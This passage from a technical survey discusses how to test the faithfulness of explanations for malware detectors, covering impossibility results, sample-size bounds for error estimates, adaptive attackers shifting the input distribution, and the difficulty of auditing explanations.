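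sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2c/(Lr))ⁿ

With L = 1, r = 0.05 and c = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. Answering the same question for ten features changing together takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. For the 135 features in Mimicus+, the formula gives about 10⁵⁴ queries. Testing one feature at a time is therefore practical, but it misses cases like the toy app, where only changes to several features at once matter.

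*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes another way around the problem, which is to score groups of features instead of individual features. It argues that a linear summary can be expected to misrepresent a highly non-linear model, but proves that attributions also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. In the toy app, scores for the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} would show a structure that separate scores for the four features hide.

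In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation reveals anything beyond the verdict. They start with all the functions the detector might be and keep those that give the same verdict on the input. An explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that also match the explanation makes the set less complex. Complexity here means how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

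By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative if they are bounded and can't change too quickly. A guarantee that the gradient stays nearly the same within some radius can also make it informative. So a stability certificate can make an explanation more useful, even though it can't prove fidelity by itself.

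The definition also excludes an explanation that only repeats the verdict. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation perfectly faithful but useless. A proven evaluation would need to exclude it too, because an explanation like this would pass any test that checks only whether a claim is true.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof of another limit. When features are strongly correlated, retraining the same model can reverse their order of importance. No ranking can then match every retrained model, stay the same after retraining and rank all the features at once. (They call a ranking of all features "complete", which is yet another meaning of the word.) They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits someone who wants to know what a training procedure usually learns, but an analyst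 investigating an alarm needs to know what the deployed detector did.

### Inputs that no explainer can handle

A test can also set a standard that no explainer could meet. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study explanations that select part of a graph or text. Such an explanation is sufficient if every input that contains the selected part gets the same verdict. They prove that an explainer can give sufficient explanations for all inputs only if no input is contained in another with a different verdict.

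Source code can easily break this condition. Suppose a program copies a string s into a buffer that holds 50 characters:

- `strcpy(buf, s);` is vulnerable.
- `if (strlen(s) < 50) strcpy(buf, s);` is safe.

The safe version contains the entire vulnerable snippet, so even an explanation that highlights the whole snippet isn't sufficient. This can't happen when every input is a list of the same features, as in Drebin+, because no complete input can be part of another.

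Weinbauer and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that nine had pairs in which one example was contained in another with a different label. The datasets covered molecules, proteins and written opinions, but not programs. In MUTAG, a standard molecule dataset, 14% of the molecules were contained in another molecule with a different label. A low sufficiency score may therefore reflect the task rather than the explainer. Weinbauer and colleagues also provide upper limits on the score that hold for every explainer, so a tester can compare an explainer's score with the best one possible.

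A weaker requirement is that the verdict stays the same when the tester deletes everything outside the explanation. An explainer can always meet it by returning the whole input. But Weinbauer and colleagues found tasks where explanations that meet it reveal nothing about the classifier.

### How many samples does an error bound need?

When a claim can't be proven for every input, a tester can estimate how often it holds. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two such rates. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same verdict. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same verdict, even if the explainer would explain that input differently. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines a similar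 rate for surrogates, the probability that the surrogate and the model agree on a random input.

The choice of rate matters because a perfect consistency rate doesn't show that an explainer credits the right features. SHAP has perfect consistency because its attributions add up to the score minus a constant, so two inputs with the same attributions must have the same score.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an estimate from n independent samples:

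P( |estimated rate − true rate| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, the tester needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses this method to estimate how often a verdict stays the same when only the explanation's features are held fixed. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the tester needs ln(40) / 0.0002 = 18,444.4 samples, rounded up to 18,445. Allowing an error of up to 0.1 would reduce this to 185.

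To compare six explanations and have all six estimates within 0.01 at once, the tester divides δ by six. This gives ln(240) / 0.0002 = 27,403.2, which rounds up to 27,404 samples. Testing six explanations instead of one takes only about 49% more samples, because the required number grows logarithmically with the number of explanations.

These numbers apply only if the explanations are fixed before the tester draws the samples. If an explainer uses the same samples to choose the best explanation, the bound has to cover every explanation the explainer could have chosen. There are about 75 million ways to choose five features out of 100. Covering all of them with an error of 0.1 takes about 1,100 samples.

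Linear explanations need far more samples, because their coefficients can take infinitely many values. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calculates that an explanation with five features out of 100 needs about 2.9 million samples for an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, although far fewer were enough in its experiments.

Evaluating an explainer, rather than a single explanation, also requires explaining many inputs. Warnecke and colleagues measured 690 seconds per app for LEMNA on DAMD, and at that rate explaining 18,445 apps would take about 147 days.

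### Why the bound lapses when attackers adapt

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the distribution the samples came from. For the toy detector, fixing {1, 3} preserved the malicious verdict for 75% of apps when the other features were common, but for only about 10% when they were rare. If attackers switch from the first kind of app to the second, the 75% estimate no longer applies, however accurate it was for the earlier apps.

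Dasgupta and colleagues point out that fidelity may need reassessing in every new setting. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser could ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Security is harder because attackers can change the setting in response to the detector, and a new assessment comes only after they have done so.

A tester could add a margin of error for changes in the mix of inputs. If no group's share of the inputs changes by more than 0.05, the true rate can't change by more than 0.05, so the total error is at most 0.06. But nobody can make an attacker stay within that limit. An absolute guarantee, such as a minimal sufficient explanation proved for all possible inputs, doesn't depend on the limit.

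Malware samples often aren't independent, because many are variants of the same program. Suppose a tester collects 18,445 apps from 187 malware families, and all apps in a family give the same result. The sample then contains at most 187 independent results, which is enough only for a margin of error of about 0.1.

### Auditing without access to the detector

A customer who doesn't trust a detector's vendor has a harder task. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs with their verdicts and explanations. Each explanation has a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the detector there.

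The auditor can check a rule only with other inputs that fall in the rule's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed is roughly inversely proportional to the probability that an input falls in the region. If the region contains one input in a million, the auditor needs at least on the order of a million inputs.

Regions can be much smaller than that. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region with probability at most 3^(1−d), which is about 10⁻⁴⁷ for d = 100.

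An auditor who can query the detector freely can create inputs inside the region instead of waiting for them to appear, so access to the detector may matter more than the amount of data. Even a successful audit shows only that the rules match the detector in their regions, and the explanations could still mislead people in other ways.

### Do results on test detectors carry over?

When researchers know a detector's rule, they can check the fidelity test itself by giving it explanations they know to be true or false. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) did this for explanations written by language models. The researchers edited what a model had learned so that they knew which of two explanations was faithful, then counted how often each fidelity measure scored that one higher. All the measures often did little or no better than chance.

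Even when the rule is known, the tester needs a formal claim, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} correctly answer different questions about the toy app.

If an explainer is supposed to work for every detector in a class, one failure on a test detector in that class proves that it doesn't. But success on a test detector is weak evidence that the explainer will work on a deployed one. Haufe and colleagues recommend benchmarks with known answers, but accept that these can validate a method only partially because they can't cover all realistic conditions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also notes that labels from such benchmarks depend on the design of the task and on how researchers altered the model.

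Testing an explainer on more detectors helps only up to a point. If it succeeds on 300 detectors drawn at random from some class, its failure rate in that class is probably below about 1%. This estimate applies to a deployed detector only if that detector resembles a random draw from the same class. A large network trained on real malware probably doesn't resemble a detector drawn from a collection of small artificial rules.

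Researchers could make test detectors more realistic by training a network of the same type as those deployed on data labelled by a known rule. They would then have to confirm that the network had learned the rule. They could do this for the toy detector by checking all 32 combinations of features, but they would need a verifier for a large detector.

The strongest solution is to build the deployed detector within a class for which a proof exists, such as detectors whose score never falls when a feature is added. No argument about transfer is then needed.

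### Matching the claim to the use

Haufe and colleagues recommend that researchers first find out what information the users of explanations need, then define that need as a formal problem and design a method to solve it. They would then analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only afterwards improve qualities such as robustness.

The step from needs to a formal problem is the hardest to prove. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a formalization can't easily be validated by formal means, and suggest seeking agreement among people from different disciplines and professions.

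The server example shows why one formal problem won't suit everyone. A developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know that the detector uses x₂, because without it every large backup would look like stolen data. An investigator looking for signs of an intrusion needs to know that x₂ is not a sign of intrusion. An explainer that gives x₂ an attribution of −50 could pass a valid test for the developer's purpose but fail a valid test for the investigator's.
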